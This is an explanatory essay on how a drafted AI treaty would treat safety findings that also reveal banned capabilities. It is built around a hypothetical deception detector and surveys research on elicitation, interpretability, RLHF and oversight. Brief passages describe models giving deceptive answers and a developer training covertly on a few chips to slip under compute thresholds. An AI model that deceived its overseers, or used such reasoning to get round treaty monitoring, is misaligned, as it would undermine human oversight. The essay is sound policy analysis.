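# Publishing AI safety findings that reveal capabilities banned by treaty: the options for research institutions

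## What a treaty ban means for safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to detect, understand and reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Much of it involves working out how AI systems learn and where their abilities come from, and the same knowledge can help someone build a more capable system. No treaty yet bans AI capabilities, but researchers have drafted agreements that would. Under such an agreement, a laboratory could have a result that would make AI safer but is illegal to share.

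A safety finding is a research result that helps people detect, understand or reduce a danger from AI. A banned capability is an ability, or a method of producing one, that a treaty forbids its parties to develop or spread. Research institutions face a difficulty when the same work produces both.

### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical institute wants to detect when a language model gives a deceptive answer, meaning one that the model internally represents as false. Its researchers trace how a model comes to store what it represents as true, and use this to build a working detector for answers that depart from it. But the same analysis also shows which parts of the training taught the model something and which were wasted. A competent developer who read it could train an equally capable model with one fifth of the computation, so a full explanation of why the detector works would also reveal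 how to make that saving.

How much a treaty ban affects safety research depends on the treaty. The most relevant draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a complete treaty text with commentary. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published it in November 2025. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, which it describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until people know how to build such a system safely, potentially for decades.

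The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the computation used to train AI systems. They would have preferred to limit what the systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The draft measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer, and sets two main thresholds, at 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) and 10²⁴ FLOP.

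| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from inspectors, listed techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Suppose the institute's original model took 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the prohibition threshold and about the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. With the institute's method, an equally capable model needs 4×10²⁴ ÷ 5 = 8×10²³ FLOP, a fifth below the threshold. Developers could then train, with permission, a model with capabilities that the treaty had put out of reach.

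Permission would still be hard to get. In the middle band, a developer must first give its training code and data to the treaty authority, the international body that applies the treaty (named the Coalition Technical Body in the draft). American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site, and they check that the code uses only techniques on a list the authority maintains. A method known only to one institute will not be on the list. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect.

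A developer who does not ask is a greater worry. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips, working at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, the original model would take eight years to train, and few people would start a run that long. The version that needs less compute would take about nineteen months. That run would still violate the agreement, but inspectors are best at finding large clusters, and the owner would no longer need one.

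The finding also changes how much capability the thresholds allow. If the saving holds at every scale, 10²⁴ FLOP can produce what used to take 5×10²⁴, and the authority would have to cut the threshold to 2×10²³ to keep the same limit on capability. It can only make that correction if it knows about the method. Under the draft, the head of the authority can change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. After that, the Executive Council (at first only the United States and China) has to approve the change.

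### Why the draft restricts research as well as computation

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is built around limits on computation, but it also restricts research, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They restrict it anyway because an AI's capability depends on both the amount of computation and the quality of the algorithms. If the treaty limited only computation, better algorithms could still make AI more capable.

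Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch clusters a third as large every year to get the same assurance, and eventually they would have to watch ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of average progress in one step. The institute's fivefold saving equals about a year and a half of average progress. Some approach other than deep learning, the present method of building AI, might also succeed with so little computation that it would fall below any threshold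 set in FLOP.

Much of the case for the draft assumes that superintelligence built with present methods would carry an unacceptable risk of human extinction and that no milder measure would be enough. Experts dispute this, and someone who thinks the danger is smaller will find a research ban hard to justify. The narrower point about algorithms doesn't depend on that assumption, because any treaty that caps training computation, whatever its purpose, grows weaker as algorithms improve. Governments that want the cap to remain effective must either keep lowering it or slow research on algorithms.

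The draft does both. It defines a class of Restricted Research, in brief, research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification of the agreement. A division of the treaty authority sorts this research into two categories. Controlled Research may go ahead if each member state monitors it and makes it available for the division to review. Each member state must prevent Banned Research within its jurisdiction. The division can revise the boundary between the categories as circumstances change, and it answers questions about that boundary.

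A method that cuts the cost of training to a fifth looks like Restricted Research on any reading. The division would decide whether it is Controlled or Banned. The difference matters to the institute because member states may not assist, encourage or share Banned Research, and the draft lists publishing as a forbidden form of help, along with funding, hosting, supervising and teaching. The treaty would bind states, so the prohibition would reach the institute through national law, with each member required to set penalties strong enough to deter its own researchers. If the method were Banned, posting the full analysis online would be an offence under that law. Sending it to a colleague for comment would probably be one too, since the clause also covers sharing and help with collaboration.

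The draft's article on research makes no exception for restricted results that come from work meant to make AI safer. The authority may, however, exempt certain training runs, including runs for safety evaluations, and research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis remains allowed as long as it does not advance general capabilities. The draft also provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries and calls for auditors and interviews to check that researchers comply.

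This could work against the draft's own aims. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a strong field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over many years. If the publication clause keeps a working deception detector from other researchers who could use it, the clause may delay that success and prolong the halt unnecessarily.

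### Where the treaty talks stand

No AI treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept that judgment when they published the proposal under the same title in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026.

That September the United States and China, the two governments whose agreement would matter most, announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which agree closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models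 before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. A day later Trump, who had resisted regulation, told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draw them up or how they would apply. Bessent said the two sides also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans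 in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Straits Times expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The wider group of states is further from having a treaty to sign. At a summit in Barbados late in 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

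Most of December's news came from companies. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that six American firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026), from the Associated Press, reports that the major AI companies gathered in Britain on 4 December, where King Charles III helped present principles for responsible AI development. Company pledges may change how a laboratory behaves, but they don't bind any state or create a treaty authority to which an institute could report a dangerous finding.

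In its *Summary*, MIRI sketches how countries might get from here to its draft. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, while each began to track its own chips and research. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits on training, and later an agreement that restricts research. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second step. The two governments have announced no exchange of notices about training runs and no limits on training, so restrictions on research, if they ever come, are several steps away.

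### What the weapons conventions already forbid and permit

For decades, treaties in biology and chemistry have banned certain capabilities while allowing work on defending against them. Some AI research already falls under these treaties.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventive). Whether a laboratory may lawfully hold a pathogen therefore depends on its purpose and the quantity. A laboratory that keeps a small sample to test a vaccine has a justification, but one that grows far more than any vaccine trial could use does not. The convention bans outright any weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread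 such agents in war or for other hostile purposes. It set up no inspectorate, so outsiders have few ways to check what a government regards as justified.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works on a similar principle but has many more rules and checks. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, and protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. A member state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals that the convention controls most tightly, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared facilities, and members report to it every year on their national protective programmes.

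Both conventions forbid members from helping others obtain the weapons. Neither has a clause on publishing like the one in MIRI's draft. The biological convention even commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

So lawfulness depends on purpose and quantity under the conventions, but on what the research makes possible under MIRI's draft. An institute that could defend a pathogen sample by pointing to its vaccine programme could not defend a training method by pointing to its deception detector. There is a reasonable ground for the difference, since a laboratory's protective purpose governs what it does with a vial but not what readers do with a published method. Nor could an inspector find the quantity of a method excessive, because one copy is enough to use it.

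Even so, the conventions already hinder some AI safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some studies of whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons could breach the two treaties. To test whether a model's advice is enough to make a working weapon, someone would have to follow it to the end. If the advice worked, they would possess a prohibited agent made only to prove that a person could make it. One government might accept this as a protective purpose, while another might see that purpose as an excuse for a weapons programme.

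Researchers can avoid the problem by grading a model's written answers, or by giving volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. But they must then infer the real danger from a substitute, which gives a developer a less certain answer about whether a model is safe to release. When a study tests the dangerous capability directly, the experiment itself may breach the treaty, before anyone considers publication. The institute with the deception detector, by contrast, had no reason to expect a restricted result when it began, so it faces the question only once it has the result.

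### The institute's options

Philosophers and security researchers would call the institute's result an information hazard. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Information can meet this definition even if nobody means harm and it was never secret. Bostrom also distinguished hazards in detailed data from hazards in a bare idea, where learning that something can be done is already dangerous. The institute's result poses both. Developers could use its analysis to train more cheaply, and rival laboratories could learn from even a single sentence announcing a fivefold saving that the search is worth their money.

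Withholding the detector also does harm, because developers elsewhere keep releasing models whose deceptive answers they might have caught with it.

Publishing everything, which is what scientists normally do, would break the law if the method is Banned Research. That leaves four courses:

- **Report.** The institute tells the treaty authority what it has found, including the part that the treaty restricts.
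- **Suppress.** It keeps the finding from the authority as well as from the public.
- **Delay.** It withholds the finding until a set date, or until some stated condition holds.
- **Publish in part.** It releases the safety conclusion and leaves out the details that would pass on the capability. Here that might mean publishing the detector's error rates without the analysis behind them.

Most of these can be combined. The institute could report the whole finding to the authority within days, publish the evidence that the detector works, and hold back the analysis until the authority has adjusted its thresholds and decided that release is lawful. Reporting and suppression cannot be combined, because a finding the authority knows about is no longer suppressed, even if few others know of it. Delay without a report is harder to classify. The institute may intend to disclose the finding on a set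 date, but until then nobody outside can tell the delay from suppression.

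## How safety research produces banned capabilities

At least five kinds of safety research can also make AI more capable. Experiments have demonstrated this for some of them, but for others people have only argued it.

### What one method can be worth

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which offers a rough scale for judging how much a finding gives away. Their range is wide, with the requirement halving every 5 to 14 months, or falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At the central estimate, a method that cuts computation by a fifth is worth between two and three months of the whole field's progress.

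A newer estimate suggests that the gain also depends on the size of the model. The earlier work implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and used other papers' results for the rest, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the gap came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. When the researchers allowed for that growth, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, and they concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed.

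A single figure for the saving, like the fivefold one in the hypothetical case, could mislead a treaty authority. A laboratory that tests its method only on a small model may underestimate what the method would do for a large one. Someone training in secret on a few chips may get a smaller saving than the one reported.

### Drawing out hidden abilities

To judge whether a model is dangerous, evaluators have to find the most it can do, which ordinary use may not reveal. They try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, or train it briefly on the task being tested. The field calls this elicitation. Elicitation gives the developer a realistic upper estimate of the model's abilities and also produces a method for reaching that level.

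One of the simplest recipes is to tell the model to reason step by step. Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), added this instruction to arithmetic problems and raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on one test from 17.7% to 78.7%. Evaluators now use the technique, and developers have built it into some reasoning models (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

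*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed many techniques that developers apply after the main training and estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. For a model trained at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the draft's separate limit on further training of existing models.

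The gain in capability is well documented, although Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and a technique that helps with one task may do little for another. It is less clear that such techniques come from safety research. Kojima and colleagues were studying reasoning, and evaluators then used the result. But an evaluator working hard at elicitation could easily find the next technique first. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed, allows for this possibility. It suggests that a company or country may want to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

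### Studying a model's internal workings

The hypothetical institute's detector came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers trace which components produce a behaviour, partly because they hope to catch faults that would not show in the model's answers. Once they know which mechanism produces a useful behaviour, a designer can build a new model around that mechanism.

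This has happened at least once. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic, 2022) describes components of transformers that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict the word that followed it. The paper argues that these components may account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned the mechanism into a test for state space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation on long texts. Existing versions did badly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, that could do the task. A model that combined H3 with two of the transformer's attention layers predicted text slightly better than a pure transformer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli and colleagues, 2023) used similar tests to design Hyena, which matched a transformer's quality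 with 20% less training computation.

The designers cite Anthropic's earlier paper, so the path from interpretability to capability is documented here, but it is uncertain how much that paper contributed. Researchers had tried neural networks on similar recall tasks for years, so the designers might have reached the same architecture without it. The 20% saving is also far smaller than the hypothetical institute's fivefold saving.

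### Training models on human judgements

A model trained only to predict text will not reliably do what a user asks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers developed much of the method to make AI follow human intentions. It also makes a model far more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues give it as their example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning performance gains that come as a side effect.

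The best-known evidence is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to versions of GPT-3, then the company's main language model. The resulting models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test and, when told to be respectful, produced about 25% fewer toxic answers. But people also preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

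A common approximation puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. Both models had first trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for the small model and 3×10²³ for the large one. The large model would fall in the draft treaty's monitored band and the small one below it, where a developer needs no approval. (The model that scored the answers had 6 billion parameters and would have needed slightly more than 10²² FLOP, so the complete recipe would not have escaped monitoring.)

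The experiment made the small model more useful but did not give it the large model's knowledge. The people judging the answers cared about whether a model followed instructions, which the original GPT-3 had never been trained to do. Training on human feedback made the models worse on some standard language tests until the team mixed some of the original training text back in. This would be a small advance under a treaty that defines capability as the knowledge a system contains, but a large one if the treaty defines it as what people can get the system to do.

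### Supervising work that people cannot check

As models take on harder problems, their trainers will increasingly be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to train and supervise models reliably even then. If they succeed, developers can also use the same methods to train models on tasks for which nobody could have supplied the answers.

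Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method in which a model labels its own training data. Given questions with proposed answers, an algorithm marks each answer true or false and searches for the set of labels with the highest score U:

U = αP − I

P measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and α sets P's weight. Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a handful of random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps any change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, though less often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

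In most tests, the method worked at least as well as human supervision. With the largest model tested, it matched training on correct labels at recognising common misconceptions. It was also 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task where models outperform people, compared with 60% for human annotators. The team also trained an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

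The capability gain appears in the paper's own experiments. Much of the gain is a saving in human labour, which a FLOP threshold would not measure.

The safety benefit is harder to establish. The method favours labels that fit together, and a model with harmful but consistent values might also produce such labels. Wen and colleagues also built a case where the method had to fail, defining the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's own idea of a good poem indicated that preference. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested techniques of this kind against three realistic difficulties and found that none worked reliably under all three.

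### Using AI to do safety research

Large AI models are too big for people to inspect fully by hand, so safety researchers have begun to delegate some of the work to AI. A system that can form a hypothesis, write the code to test it and interpret the result would greatly speed up safety research. The same system could also look for cheaper ways to train models. The *Singapore Consensus* lists AI research and development among the potentially dangerous capabilities that evaluators should assess.

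*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, is an early and modest example. The team had GPT-4 write an explanation of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the team scored the explanation by how well the prediction matched the real activity. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

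This project did not demonstrably make any model more capable. It is linked to capabilities by the argument that tools built for safety research could be useful for other work, and the strength of that argument depends on what the institute builds. A tool that only describes neurons would be of little use for anything else. A general research agent, together with the training that made it good at research, could itself be a banned capability even if all its discoveries were harmless.

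### What safety benchmarks measure

Individual cases don't show how common the overlap is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, to examine whether models score better on safety simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

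They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on that combination as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means opposite rankings.

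| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising hard tasks | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Supervising hard tasks | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
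| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. The choice of measure could reverse the result. Two ways of scoring calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy on the same questions.

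The study measures whether capability improves safety scores. A treaty authority needs to know the reverse, whether work on a safety problem will produce capability, and a correlation can't show that. The results matter most for tests where the only way to score well is to build a better model. For example, a laboratory that reports progress on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has probably advanced capability, whatever it calls the work. The study doesn't cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it gives no estimate for the kind of research in the hypothetical case.

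A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary by the study's authors, questioned the method, noting that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training. The two scores could rise together for that reason alone, and a researcher could lower the correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. One of the authors agreed that the correlations imply no causal connection and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point, best applied to models that developers trained in similar ways.

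Later work supports parts of the finding but makes its exact figures look less reliable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, followed their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for one part of BBQ. But Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. An appendix to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses the *Safetywashing* data, similarly reports that the benchmarks weakly correlated with capability were mostly weakly correlated with each other too, apart from three jailbreak tests. A benchmark can therefore have a low correlation with capability without measuring safety.

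The number of models tested also affects these correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. One safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 across twenty. The paper used different benchmarks from *Safetywashing*, so it is not a replication. Still, the result is a reason to trust the broad division in *Safetywashing* between tests that correlate with capability and tests that don't, more than any single percentage from its 26 models.

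### How much safety research is affected

Many safety researchers think that most of their work adds little to capability. Much of it doesn't change how anyone trains a model. The field is also small compared with the commercial effort to improve AI, whose researchers would probably find most useful methods soon anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made a version of this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He added that withholding such a method would at best postpone progress, because people would underestimate their models until someone found the method and capabilities jumped.

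The analysis by Bucknall and colleagues offers some support for the first point. They asked which safety research rivals such as the United States and China could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, helping the other side catch up, exposing secrets or creating openings for sabotage. Two areas looked easiest:

- **Verification.** This means methods for confirming a claim about an AI system, for example how much computation a training run used. The two sides can often limit the check to facts they have already declared. Mathematical proofs about a system are an exception, since they might uncover properties that its developer didn't know about.
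- **Protocols.** Shared procedures, such as a common standard for reporting AI incidents, mostly write down what both sides already know.

They considered shared infrastructure and evaluation methods harder cases. Software and computers for safety research can also serve capability research, and good evaluations depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Sharing a test for biased answers would still reveal much less than sharing a technique for eliciting a model's best performance on a dangerous task.

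The argument about size seems right today but is weaker under a treaty. If a ban stopped most commercial research on better algorithms, safety laboratories would be among the few places still studying how models learn. A saving worth three months of progress is easy to ignore at the field's current pace, but it would matter much more if it were the only advance that year. Other laboratories would also be less likely to find the method soon, because the treaty would forbid them to look for it.

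### Separable findings

Whether an institute can publish any part of a dangerous result depends on how closely the safety lesson is tied to the method. A finding is separable if people can state and use the lesson without learning the restricted method. People can usually state the lesson without the method, but in most of the examples they would have trouble using it. The table shows this for each example, assuming the treaty had banned the method.

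| Example | What the researchers could have published alone | What other laboratories would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | A warning that standard tests underestimate models | The means to measure their own models properly |
| Components that copy earlier patterns | The claim that researchers can trace how a model learns from its prompt | The mechanism, and with it any way to check the claim |
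| InstructGPT | The lower rates of false and toxic answers | The means to train their own models in the same way |
| Self-labelling | The cases in which the method fails | A way to supervise tasks that people can't check |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | The explanations of GPT-2's neurons | The means to explain other models |

The findings in the last example are the easiest to separate from the banned capability. OpenAI could have released a description of every neuron in GPT-2 without revealing how it had built GPT-4. When an AI system does the research, the banned capability may be entirely in the system and not in the findings.

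Findings about self-labelling can be separated from the algorithm only where the method fails. A developer who learns that a model's labels can be consistent and still miss what people want has a reason not to rely on them, and doesn't need the algorithm to act on that warning. Safety researchers publish many results like this, which describe a weakness without offering a remedy. The finding that self-labelling works is useful only with the algorithm. The same is true of InstructGPT for other developers, though OpenAI's customers could benefit from a better-behaved model without knowing how the company had trained it.

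Step-by-step reasoning is also hard to withhold, because the whole method fits in a sentence. If the researchers had announced only that a simple instruction greatly improved arithmetic, others would have tried a few dozen instructions and probably found the right one within days.

Anthropic's researchers could not have explained how a model learns from its prompt without describing the copying components it uses to do so. They would also have struggled to know that this mechanism was worth withholding, because a different team, working on a different kind of model, later turned it into a design test.

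## Deciding whether a finding is restricted

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the treaty authority's Research Controls division decides whether a finding is restricted. Each member state must also have an agency that explains the restricted categories to researchers and receives their reports of accidental discoveries. But the draft has no rules for what happens inside an institute before it reports a discovery.

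### A review procedure

American biology does have such rules. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, for example by helping it spread, if the consequences for society could be serious. Applicants must state in writing whether their project fits that description or might later fit it. If it might, a committee of at least five qualified people with no conflict of interest assesses the risks and benefits with the applicant. The funding agency checks every statement and sends uncertain projects to a single independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. A researcher who gets a prohibited result unexpectedly must stop work and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

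The policy mainly governs which experiments the government will pay for, and it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign organisation or person of concern is involved. Its sequence of steps would still suit an AI finding:

1. The researchers notice that a result might be restricted, stop circulating drafts and tell a named person at the institute.
2. A small committee from outside the project examines the result. At least one member should know how developers train large models, because a specialist in deception might not recognise a saving in computation.
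3. The committee sends its assessment to the national agency, which passes it to the treaty authority.
4. The authority classifies the finding as unrestricted, Controlled or Banned and gives the institute its reasons.
5. The institute can appeal to people who took no part in the decision. The authority also reconsiders on a fixed date, or sooner if similar work appears elsewhere.

The committee would first ask what a competent reader could do with the finding. The institute's full analysis would let a developer train models more cheaply, while the detector alone would only let the developer check a model's answers.

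The committee would then ask how large the saving is. Some methods save more on large models than on small ones, so a single number isn't enough. The committee should also report the model sizes on which the researchers measured the saving, and how far one would have to extrapolate to reach the treaty's thresholds.

The committee also needs to know whether the method is new. Withholding a method that every developer already uses would achieve little. An institute can search published papers but can't see what companies do privately. The authority is better placed to know, since under the draft it receives the code for every training run above 10²² FLOP.

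Finally, the committee would consider whether the finding can be separated into restricted and unrestricted parts. This affects how much the institute must withhold, but not whether the training method is restricted. If the authority classifies the paper as a single item, the detector's error rates become secret along with the analysis. American officials avoid this problem by marking each paragraph's classification separately, and the authority could do the same.

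Neither the institute nor the authority is a neutral judge. The institute wants to publish, while the authority would take the blame for a dangerous release but lose little if useful research stayed hidden. An appeal to outsiders would help, but the draft doesn't offer one. Researchers, organisations and member states may ask the Research Controls division to clarify or move a boundary, but the same division drew that boundary. Either the United States or China can also veto the authority's decisions, so one government could keep a restriction in place after everyone else wanted to relax it. The draft also sets no deadline for an answer, whereas the American biology policy sets one but, like the draft, offers no appeal.

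### The boundary in MIRI's two drafts

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty article on research. The earlier one, *Article VIII*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later one, in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, restricts much less.

| Type of research | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for training AI | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Significant increases in capability toward superintelligence, or dramatic cuts in computation |
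| Training spread across many sites | All methods, and any designed for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the thresholds |
| Alternatives to machine learning | All | Only work that materially advances toward superintelligence |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Exempt unless the work advances general abilities toward superintelligence |
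| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | Better designs and manufacturing |

The institute's fivefold saving is restricted under both drafts. Under the earlier draft, any improvement in efficiency is enough. The later draft doesn't specify how large a "dramatic" reduction is, but Scher and colleagues use the transformer's 7.2-fold saving to illustrate the kind of jump they fear, and a fivefold saving isn't far below that.

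If the institute's analysis cut computation by only 20%, the earlier draft would still cover it, but the later draft probably would not. The earlier draft might also restrict the detector, because a developer could use it during training to reward truthful answers, and a more truthful model is arguably more capable. Under the later draft, a detector that made models somewhat more reliable would be hard to describe as a significant step toward superintelligence.

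The exemption for applications wouldn't help the institute much. If the institute had found the same method while building a model to read medical scans, the exemption would cover that model, but the method would still be restricted if it also made general-purpose models cheaper to train.

The later draft would restrict less safety research, but small reductions in computation can accumulate. Seven methods that each cut computation by 20% would together reduce it to 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the original amount if their effects combined fully. That is almost the institute's fivefold reduction, and each method might pass review on its own. An authority using the later wording would need to keep a running total of these reductions.

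The document's article and commentary also conflict. The article covers significant advances, but Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is close to the earlier draft. An institute with a 20% saving could cite the article in its favour, while a cautious official could cite the commentary against it. Negotiators could settle most such disputes by setting a threshold in the text, such as a 30% saving at a stated model size.

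### The whitelist

Only the later draft includes the AI Technique Whitelist, the list of approved techniques that inspectors consult before a monitored run. The whitelist determines what developers may use in a large training run, but what people may study and share depends on the research categories.

This gives the authority some protection against its own mistakes. If reviewers wrongly cleared the institute's analysis and a journal published it, no developer could lawfully use the method in a monitored run until the authority added it to the list. Inspectors who found an unlisted method in a developer's code would also have evidence that someone had done restricted research. The protection doesn't cover runs below 10²² FLOP or people training in secret.

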